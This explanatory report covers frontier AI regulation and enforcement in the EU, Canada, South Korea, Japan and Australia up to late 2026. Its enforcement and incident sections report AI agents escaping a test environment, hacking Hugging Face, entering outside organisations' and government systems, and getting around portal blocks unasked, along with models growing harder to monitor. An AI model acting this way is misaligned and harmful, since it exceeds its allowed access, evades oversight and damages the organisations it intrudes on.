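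Party groups did not predict positions well in this dispute. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, belonged to Renew, which also included Macron's party and the FDP. The other, Brando Benifei, was an Italian Social Democrat whose party was in opposition to Giorgia Meloni's government.

Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reported that the joint paper attributed the risks to how people applied AI systems, not to the technology itself. British Conservatives had made much the same case that year. It is a poor argument for leaving frontier models alone, because a hospital or bank that builds a product on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data and has little control over the safeguards. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the governments also objected to untested norms. This objection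 was fairer, since the science of testing was young and fixed compliance costs are a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. The institutions reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and all 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024. The Parliament got legal duties backed by fines, and the three governments got a code that would set out the details and that developers could follow to show they complied. The final threshold also protected European companies, because few models exceeded it at the time and the leading ones were American.

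### What the Act requires of frontier developers

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents and, on request, give them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open models have exemptions.

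Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can partly make up for the weaknesses of a compute threshold by also designating models below it, for example because of their abilities or number of users.

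Article 55 of the Act then requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model by standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests that it documents;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible remedies;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties put the Act at level 3. It doesn't reach level 4, because a developer may run the tests itself, but it includes much of level 5. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than the maximum for a violation of California's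 SB 53. But developers don't need permission to release a model, so the Commission would normally act on one already in use.

The Parliament gave its final approval on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the figures by group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 153 | 1 | 4 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 129 | 0 | 1 |
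| Renew (liberal) | 80 | 2 | 7 |
| Greens/EFA | 58 | 6 | 0 |
| ECR (conservative) | 38 | 8 | 13 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 41 | 1 | 11 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| Non-attached | 20 | 7 | 9 |

The Left was the only group with a majority against. MEPs from the three countries that had resisted the model rules also voted heavily in favour, by 65 to 7 in the French delegation, 61 to 5 in the German and 58 to none in the Italian. But the law covered much else, including police use of facial recognition and a ban on social scoring, so an MEP could support it without caring much about frontier models.

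### Competitiveness and the code of practice

The European election of June 2024 moved the Parliament to the right. Most of the far right joined two new groups, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. That September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, argued in a report for the Commission that the EU was falling behind the United States in technology, partly because of heavy regulation. Some companies were also releasing AI products later in Europe than in America. Politicians who had praised the Act as a model for the world began to describe it as a burden.

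The Commission nevertheless published the code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must send the AI Office a safety framework and, by the time they release each covered model, a report on it. They must also use independent outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. This takes signatories part of the way to level 4. The code sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

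OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies, unlike a company that stays out of Britain's voluntary system.

That month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the model rules and the high-risk rules. The Commission refused, and the duties on new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market got until August 2027 to comply.

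### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

Business had more success with the high-risk rules. On 18 November 2025 Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz of the CDU, called for a 12-month delay to them. The next day the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The official reasons, set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and inspection systems the rules needed.

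| Duty | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
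| Commission's power to enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The new dates come from the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the omnibus did not suspend or delay any duty on general-purpose models. The omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

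The omnibus delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules but not its rules for frontier models. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member who helped steer it through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Her Renew counterpart, Michael McNamara of Ireland, said more accurately that the changes extended certain timelines while preserving the Act's architecture.

In March 2026 the Parliament backed its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). It passed the final text on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The table combines the votes recorded in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* with the groups' arguments, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light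 to simplification of EU rules*.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | View of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 | Cuts red tape, in Kokalari's words |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 | Not reported |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 11 | Simplification did not go far enough |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 | No need to reopen the Act |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 | Did not go far enough |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 | Did not go far enough |
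| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 | Did not go far enough |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 | No need to reopen the Act |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 | No common position |

ECR, the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations, which wanted deeper cuts, accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. The Patriots also tried to have the deal rejected but lost by 468 votes to 135. The Greens and The Left accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail". Most Greens still voted for the omnibus, perhaps because it also banned "nudifier" apps, which create fake sexual images of real people.

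The omnibus did not change the frontier rules, so none of these votes tested support for them. The rules probably stayed unchanged partly because the official case for delay did not apply to them. They did not depend on the missing standards or on national authorities, because developers could follow the code and the Commission would enforce the rules. They also applied mostly to American companies, so delaying them would have helped fewer European businesses than delaying the high-risk rules.

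### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission's powers over frontier developers began on 2 August 2026, when the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on their Article 55 duties.

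That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

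Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts testing done before a model's release, which left it unclear whether the Hugging Face hack was covered, according to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. If the exemption applies, the EU cannot use its strongest powers in response to some accidents that happen while a company tests a new model, even when they harm outsiders. The Commission may still be able to act under the companies' duty to secure their models.

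Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Enforcement has been much milder so far. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

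An open letter described in the same newsletter called on EU leaders to move beyond information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU must be able to check figures such as the computation used in training. This reliance on companies' declarations is a serious weakness in the Act, and the AI Office's safety unit, with about 40 staff, can do only limited checking.

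### German and French parties in late 2026

The CDU, its Bavarian sister party and the SPD govern Germany. Axel Voss, a CDU member of the European Parliament, said in the autumn that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the EU had neglected liability for harm caused by AI. His criticism was awkward for the CDU because Commission President Ursula von der Leyen is also a member. Merz's 2025 call for delay is better evidence of the government's priorities than one member's remark, although it concerned only the high-risk rules.

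German members backed the omnibus by 66 to 11, with 13 abstentions. None of the members from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which belongs to the Europe of Sovereign Nations group, voted for it. Lukas Sieper, a German member elected for the small Party of Progress, supported the open letter on enforcement.

French members were far less willing to support the omnibus, with seven voting for it, nine against and 57 abstaining. Most French members of Renew and the Socialists abstained, and the Patriots, whose French members come from Marine Le Pen's National Rally, refused to support the compromise, according to Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus*. Macron had asked for a delay seven months earlier, but most of his own party's members did not vote for the law that granted it. Renew complained that the changes were too modest, so their abstentions do not show that they wanted to keep the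 original dates.

Macron's emphasis has changed since 2023, when his government resisted binding rules for foundation models. In November 2026 he warned of risks to "our collective security" and asked for independent, public evaluation of the most advanced models, though he still chose to pursue this through a voluntary agreement. He cannot run again when France elects its next president in April 2027.

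### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted the meeting that produced an agreement called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has three main parts.

Governments, researchers and developers agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their findings in a standard format without sensitive material, and create a public repository. This could make models easier to compare, but the signatories did not specify which tests they would run or by when.

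In the second part, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to set up ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. The signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has little effect in countries without such standards.

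The signatories will share information about serious incidents and warning signs, and governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

The Dutch government lists nine states as signatories of the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives six countries and ten companies. Germany and Italy, France's partners in the 2023 dispute, are on neither list. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign either, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

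CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked means of enforcement. It has no penalties, deadlines or common limits on risk, so it belongs at level 1, like the Bletchley agreement three years earlier. The Act already requires more in most respects from companies that sell models in the EU. The promise about shutdowns during training and internal use may be the most useful addition, because it is unclear how far the Act applies at that stage, but no authority can enforce it.

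## Canada, South Korea and Japan, 2022 to 2026: a lapsed bill, a binding law and a law without penalties

While the European Union was writing its AI Act, governing parties in Canada, South Korea and Japan also drew up binding duties for AI developers. Of the three, only South Korea has such duties in force. The Canadian Liberals' bill lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) outlined strict rules for frontier developers in 2024 but passed a law without penalties a year later.

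### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 16 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. It was the third part of Bill C-27, which was otherwise about privacy. AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations, as the law firm Blakes explained in *Federal Government Proposes New Law*.

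Companies would have had to find out whether their systems were high-impact and, if so, reduce the risks and monitor whether their precautions worked. KYE Protocol's *AIDA*, a compliance checklist, also lists duties to keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system and notify the minister of serious harm. The minister could have ordered a company to withdraw a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. For the worst offences, fines could have reached C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

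On the scale of obligation, AIDA combined levels 2 and 3 with part of level 5. It did not include level 4, because the minister could have ordered an audit only after suspecting a breach. In 2022 it was unclear whether the bill would apply to frontier models. The government tried to settle this in November 2023 by proposing amendments that added specific duties for general-purpose systems.

In a 2023 paper, the government said the law would take effect no earlier than 2025, after consultations on the regulations, according to DLA Piper's *Canada releases companion paper on Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023). In the meantime the Liberals relied on a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, launched in September 2023. Canada was therefore at level 1, with a promise of stricter rules.

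### What the opposition parties objected to

Critics in parliamentary debates often complained that AIDA had little substance, because it left key definitions and requirements to regulations that nobody had drafted (HR Insider, *ISED Releases Companion to Proposed AI Law*). Conservatives added that the bill gave the innovation minister too much power. The new AI and Data Commissioner would have been an official in that minister's department, which also promoted the industry.

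New Democrats were more willing to regulate AI, but they thought AI needed its own bill. They asked the Speaker for a separate vote on AIDA, and he allowed one. The Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, was willing to send the bill to committee but wanted to protect the province's privacy law from a weaker federal one.

The Liberals had a fair answer to the complaint about substance. A law that fixed the details in 2022 would have missed general-purpose chatbots entirely, whereas later regulations could have covered them. The objection about the minister was stronger, because the bill would have given wide powers to a department that had a reason not to use them. An independent regulator would have solved that problem without weakening the duties.

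The Liberals had no majority, so they needed support from at least one of these parties. A House of Commons committee began reviewing Bill C-27 line by line in the spring of 2024. It started with the privacy sections, stalled there and never reached AIDA. Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and suspended Parliament the same day, which ended the bill after two and a half years.

The Liberals had delayed their own AI rules by tying them to privacy, much as Labour later did in Britain with copyright. The opposition parties also delayed AIDA, but they never had the chance to vote down its final version.

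### The 2025 election and Mark Carney's government

Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau and led the Liberals to victory on 28 April 2025, again without a majority. In their platform, they promised money for data centres and other digital infrastructure, a tax credit for smaller businesses that adopted AI, and a criminal offence for sexual deepfakes. They did not promise to revive AIDA, and no other main party made the testing of frontier models a prominent pledge. Carney's government therefore gave up a policy that the previous Liberal government had put before Parliament, but it has not broken an election promise on this subject.

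Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said within weeks that he would put less weight on regulation than on the economic benefits of AI. The government published its AI strategy in June 2026. Conservatives called the 50-page document "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. The New Democrats called it "reckless and inadequate", as Strickland (2026) reported in *NDP MP Calls Federal AI Strategy ‘Superficial’*. Neither criticism commits the party that made it to imposing duties on AI developers.

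In the same two weeks, the government introduced a privacy bill that Karadeglija (2026), in *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies*, calls long-awaited. The bill revived the privacy half of Bill C-27 without the AI half.

Bill C-34, on digital safety, is the nearest thing to a successor to AIDA. It would give AI chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, which includes reducing the risk of harmful content and having a protocol for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that two campaigners, including Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, welcomed the bill as a first step.

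A mass shooting in February 2026 made Bill C-34 more urgent. The attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school. That September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had discussed the use of a gun in a classroom with the attacker and had told her how to get around its safeguards. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. Carney said Parliament would deal with AI safety that session, but CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law.

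Bill C-34 would set binding rules for how chatbots treat their users, but it would leave Canada at level 1 on frontier testing. Its reported duties do not cover the dangers for which governments test frontier models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and do not include giving test results to officials. Robert Diab, a law professor, told CityNews that the bill and existing offences would together give prosecutors adequate tools, which may be right for a chatbot that encourages violence.

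Solomon has acknowledged the gap between the two subjects. In Vancouver on 10 November 2026 he said that Canada already regulated many uses of AI, and gave the example of medical devices, which need approval before sale. He described what was happening "at the frontier", where a system might do something its makers did not intend, as "a real concern". Jäger (2026), in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, reported his answers to it:

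- another $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which works on model testing and incident reporting;
- a partnership with Britain to track cases of models behaving in unintended ways;
- a Technology Stability Board, through which countries would cooperate on testing, incident reports and the release of models;
- $150 million from Canada and Germany for the researcher Yoshua Bengio's attempt to build an AI that cannot "go rogue".

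None of these requires a developer to do anything. At a Montreal conference in September, Solomon also promised a digital regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator*). But a regulator can enforce only the duties Parliament gives it, and the government has not proposed a duty to test frontier models.

The international board is Solomon's most ambitious idea. He discussed it with other G7 ministers in September, after Carney had raised it with their leaders. Canada has good reason to prefer joint action because it can do little by itself about models that American companies build and test in the United States. But Carney modelled the proposal on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and whose recommendations national authorities have to put into law. Canada would still need legislation like AIDA to enforce whatever the new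 board agreed.

### AI agents and the Canadian government's systems

On 30 September 2026 the research firm Transluce said AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Their tactics resembled activity that Transluce had earlier traced to OpenAI, but the firm did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

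The reported response that week came from officials, not the parties. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found no sign that the agents had got in. Transluce had told the government about the attempts only two days before publishing, almost four months after the first attempt.

This delay is a better argument for a reporting duty than the attempts themselves, which failed. AIDA might not have helped because, unlike New York's law, it would have required a report only when a system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. A Canadian duty would have to cover near misses and behaviour during a company's internal tests to be sure of including a case like this one.

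On 30 November the government disclosed a more serious incident. It had found unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks, apparently by attackers using AI tools. Carney confirmed the next day that they had compromised some data. He again looked abroad for rules on AI developers. According to ABC News' *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack* (2026), he promised tighter defences, called for international cooperation and welcomed Britain's plan to put AI safeguards on the G20's agenda in 2027.

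*MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (Legree, 2026) reports that members of several parties have shown interest in a permanent House of Commons committee on AI. Such a committee could question ministers and companies, and the next AI bill might not have to wait behind work on privacy the way AIDA did.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its law during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol, of the conservative People Power Party, declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly, where the opposition Democratic Party held a majority, impeached him eleven days later. On 26 December, 260 of the 264 members present voted for the AI Basic Act, one voted against and three abstained. Both main parties had agreed on the text beforehand, according to the official statement in MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI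 law to go into full force as planned* (2026).

The parties could agree partly because the Act promotes the AI industry as well as regulating it. It supports research, data centres and training, and regulates three groups of systems. Generative AI must be labelled, "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care must have human oversight, and the most powerful models must meet separate safety requirements.

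These safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure California also uses and ten times the European threshold. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the Act left the number to an enforcement decree, the detailed rules that a ministry writes under a law. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on how they have done this.

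That is level 3 on the scale, because the company runs its own assessment and the ministry receives the results. The ministry can also order a company to correct a violation or suspend a service. Those powers are part of level 5, but nobody needs the ministry's permission to release a model.

Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the country's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. South Korea was arguably the first individual country with such a law in force, but the European Union's duties on new models had applied since August 2025, and California's law took effect three weeks before South Korea's.

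### What the new president changed

Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidential election of 3 June 2025, after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon. He had campaigned on investing 100 trillion won in AI to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. His party had already helped to pass a frontier law, so he did not need to promise one. That spring, though, a Democratic member of the Assembly had proposed postponing the Act's regulatory parts for three years.

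Lee's government kept the starting date but softened enforcement. The ministry consulted on a draft decree from 12 November to 22 December 2025 and promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that the ministry then refused requests to suspend the duties as well as the fines. The Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026.

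IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the government neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It notes that the "National AI Committee", which oversees the law, became the "National AI Strategy Committee", and quotes official documents saying that the grace period should have an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The new name is weak evidence, since a committee can plan for growth and still supervise. The quotation is much stronger evidence, because it is the ministry's own description of what the delay should achieve.

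Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, offers it in South Korea in March 2026 and never reports on its risks. It breaks the law from the start, but the ministry will not fine it that year. Once the grace period ends, on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, the ministry could order the developer to report and fine it for ignoring the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (Park 2026), or about $20,000. California can fine a large developer roughly 50 times as much for a single violation.

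Sources disagree on whether the ministry has paused more than fines. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* states that officials can still carry out inspections, demand data and suspend services during the grace period. But Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reports that the pause also covers fact-finding investigations. Yoo's account is more likely to be right because it describes the government's own announcement on the eve of the law's start. If so, the ministry has for now given up its main way of finding violations that companies do not admit.

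The ministry's power to suspend a service is a greater threat to a large company than the fine, and the threat will grow if the ministry ever uses that power. Until then, companies comply mainly to stay on good terms with the government. The US government's trade guide, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, advises American companies to check that they comply before they launch a product in South Korea.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

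Japan's LDP has governed for most of the past 70 years, and in early 2024 some of its members wanted binding rules for frontier AI. That February, a party project team published an outline for a law on developers of large foundation models. Companies designated by the government would have had to test their models for serious dangers, with outsiders involved, and report to the government on how they were meeting their duties, or face penalties. The outline was at level 3, or level 4 if the outsiders were to run tests before release.

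The LDP lost its lower-house majority in the October 2024 election and stayed in office as a minority government. An expert panel advised the government to rely on existing laws and voluntary guidelines where it could, and to legislate only where companies' own efforts were not enough. Ministers also worried that Japan was falling behind. In a government survey published in 2024, only about 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. The LDP said it wanted to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

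Japan's upper house passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The Act set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to adopt a national AI plan. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the Act has no penalty for those that refuse. It also has no compute threshold or separate rules for frontier models.

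The government had no majority in the lower house and needed opposition votes. The Constitutional Democratic Party, then the largest opposition party, supported the bill, while the Communists opposed it. A stricter bill might also have won a majority, so the government's lack of seats is a poor explanation for the missing penalties. Either the LDP's priorities had changed since the 2024 outline, or the project team had never spoken for the leadership.

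A law without penalties has some advantages. Companies may tell officials more when they do not fear a fine, and Japan could pass its Act in three months, while Canada's bill was still unfinished after two and a half years. But officials cannot make an unwilling company take part, which is also the weakness of Britain's voluntary system.

The LDP, now under Sanae Takaichi, won a large majority in the February 2026 lower-house election, so it could pass a binding law. Its clearest commitment on frontier models since then is November's Paris Call, which is international and voluntary. The Dutch government lists Japan as a signatory.

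### The three countries on the scale of obligation

| Country | Strictest proposal from a governing party | Position after the election | Rules for frontier developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | AIDA, 2022: levels 2 and 3, part of 5 | Carney's Liberals did not revive it | Level 1; Bill C-34 on chatbots not yet law |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, 2024: level 3, part of 5 | Lee's Democrats kept it but delayed fines | Level 3, part of 5, with no fines before 22 January 2027 |
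| Japan | LDP project team, 2024: level 3, possibly 4 | The LDP passed a law without penalties | Level 1 |

Canada and Japan are at the same level, although only Japan has an AI law, because neither can require a frontier developer to hand over a test result. South Korea's law allows it to do so, but a developer that ignored this duty in 2026 would not have been fined, so the difference between South Korea and the other two is smaller in practice than the table suggests.

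All three governments moved towards lighter treatment of developers after their strictest proposals, but at different stages. Canada's Liberals let a bill lapse, and Japan's LDP dropped an outline before it became a bill. South Korea's Democrats had already voted for a law, and repealing it would have meant undoing an agreement between the two main parties. They could still weaken its enforcement through a ministry decision, which a later minister can reverse without the Assembly's approval.

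## Australia and New Zealand, 2023 to 2026: guardrails dropped, then safety duties proposed

Anthony Albanese's Labor government in Australia has changed course on AI rules twice. In September 2024 it proposed ten compulsory "guardrails" for risky AI, and in December 2025 it dropped them and relied on existing law. In November 2026 it promised to impose six legal duties on frontier developers and create a regulator to enforce them. Canada and Japan also dropped their strictest proposals, but neither has returned to them. New Zealand, whose National-led government had preferred light regulation, held a general election three days before the Australian announcement.

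### The ten guardrails of 2024

Australian ministers had doubts about voluntary promises as early as the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, asked for more accountability. In January 2024, after a public consultation, the government said it was considering compulsory rules for AI in high-risk settings. Ed Husic, the industry minister, published detailed proposals on 5 September 2024.

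Husic wanted the rules to cover AI systems whose intended use could seriously harm people's rights, health or safety. He also wanted to cover general-purpose models, because nobody could foresee everything that customers might do with them. Half of the guardrails concerned testing and transparency. Companies would have had to:

- test a model or system before release and monitor it afterwards;
- tell people when they were dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content;
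- give other companies in the supply chain information about data, models and systems;
- keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
- complete a "conformity assessment", a formal check that the system met the rules.

The other five dealt with accountability, risk management, data protection, human control and a way for people to challenge decisions.

The package was close to level 3 on the scale of obligation because officials could have used the records to check a company's tests. It could have reached level 4 only if the law had required an outside body to carry out the conformity assessment before release. Husic left open whether the developer, an independent assessor or the government would do the assessment.

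The scope was much wider than in California or the European Union. Husic proposed to cover all general-purpose models, with no compute threshold, but asked whether to narrow the group using a technical measure such as training computation. Without such a limit, the law could have put the same duties on OpenAI and on a university that released a small model. He also left open whether to amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law to amend them together, or write a single AI Act.

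Companies got a voluntary AI safety standard at the same time, according to Public Spectrum, a news site on government technology. Australia was therefore at level 1 while it decided on the binding rules.

In November 2024 a Labor-chaired Senate committee recommended a single law for high-risk uses of AI that would explicitly include general-purpose models. Its Coalition members, from the conservative alliance of the Liberal and National parties, dissented. They wanted a framework that protected national security and intellectual property without giving up the jobs and growth that AI might bring. The Greens and David Pocock, an independent senator, generally favoured stronger rules.

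### The 2025 election and the National AI Plan

Labor had not introduced a bill by the election of 3 May 2025. It campaigned mainly on health care and the cost of living. It had proposed the guardrails while in government, but they were not among its main election promises, and it later dropped them.

Labor dropped the guardrails even though it had the votes to pass them. It had won a large majority in the House of Representatives and could pass bills in the Senate with the support of the Greens alone. But Albanese left Husic out of the new cabinet and gave the industry ministry to Tim Ayres. Husic later argued for an AI Act from the backbenches.

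In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended that ministers pause work on the guardrails until reviews of existing law had identified the gaps. It regarded AI-specific rules as a last resort and estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over ten years.

That November the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute. The Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* lists its functions as evaluating emerging AI abilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. The institute had no legal right to demand a model from a developer, so the arrangement was still level 1.

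The National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, set the guardrails aside. Its safety chapter, the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, made every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for identifying and responding to harms, and promised targeted laws "where needed". In April 2026 ministers replied to the Senate committee, 17 months after it had asked for a new law. They wrote in the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) that existing laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

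Relying on existing regulators is reasonable for most uses of AI, as it was in Britain, because they already know their industries. A separate AI law could give a bank two sets of duties for the same lending decision. Australia also buys its frontier models from abroad, so a strict law might delay products without changing how developers build the models.

Existing law is much less useful for testing frontier models. Privacy, consumer and discrimination laws mostly apply once somebody has used a system and caused harm. They do not require developers to give officials their test results or report near misses. The Productivity Commission was right that the government should look for gaps before legislating, but this gap was easy to find. Husic had included general-purpose models in the proposed guardrails in 2024 because no list of particular uses could cover them.

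### The change of policy in July 2026

Albanese changed direction in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. Three months earlier, his ministers had been describing existing law as the foundation of their approach to AI. In the speech, he announced a set of Australian Standards for AI and an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate them. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that he expected to introduce legislation in early 2027.

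He gave economic and strategic reasons. He said Australia should become "more resilient and more sovereign" and warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". He still wanted frontier companies to invest. In *From Principles to Power Points*, the law firm Clayton Utz understood him to mean that access to the Australian market would come with conditions.

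According to the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*, the July programme built on expectations for data centres that the government had published in March, and was meant to spread the benefits of AI as well as keep people safe. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) also lists national security, online safety, disinformation and possible copyright reforms as parts of the programme. The six duties for frontier developers came four months later.

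On 24 July, within days of the speech, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, warned about increasingly capable AI agents after OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face during a test. In August Parliament set up a joint committee on AI, with a Labor chair and a Liberal co-chair. Nobody at the directorate or in Parliament knew yet that an OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government system.

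### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web portal with figures from Australia's public health insurance system. It reached both public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) gives this as the government's account. Nobody had asked the model to attack the site.

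OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the breach until September, at least 75 days after it happened. Albanese made the breach public late that month. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Three other government systems might also have been affected.

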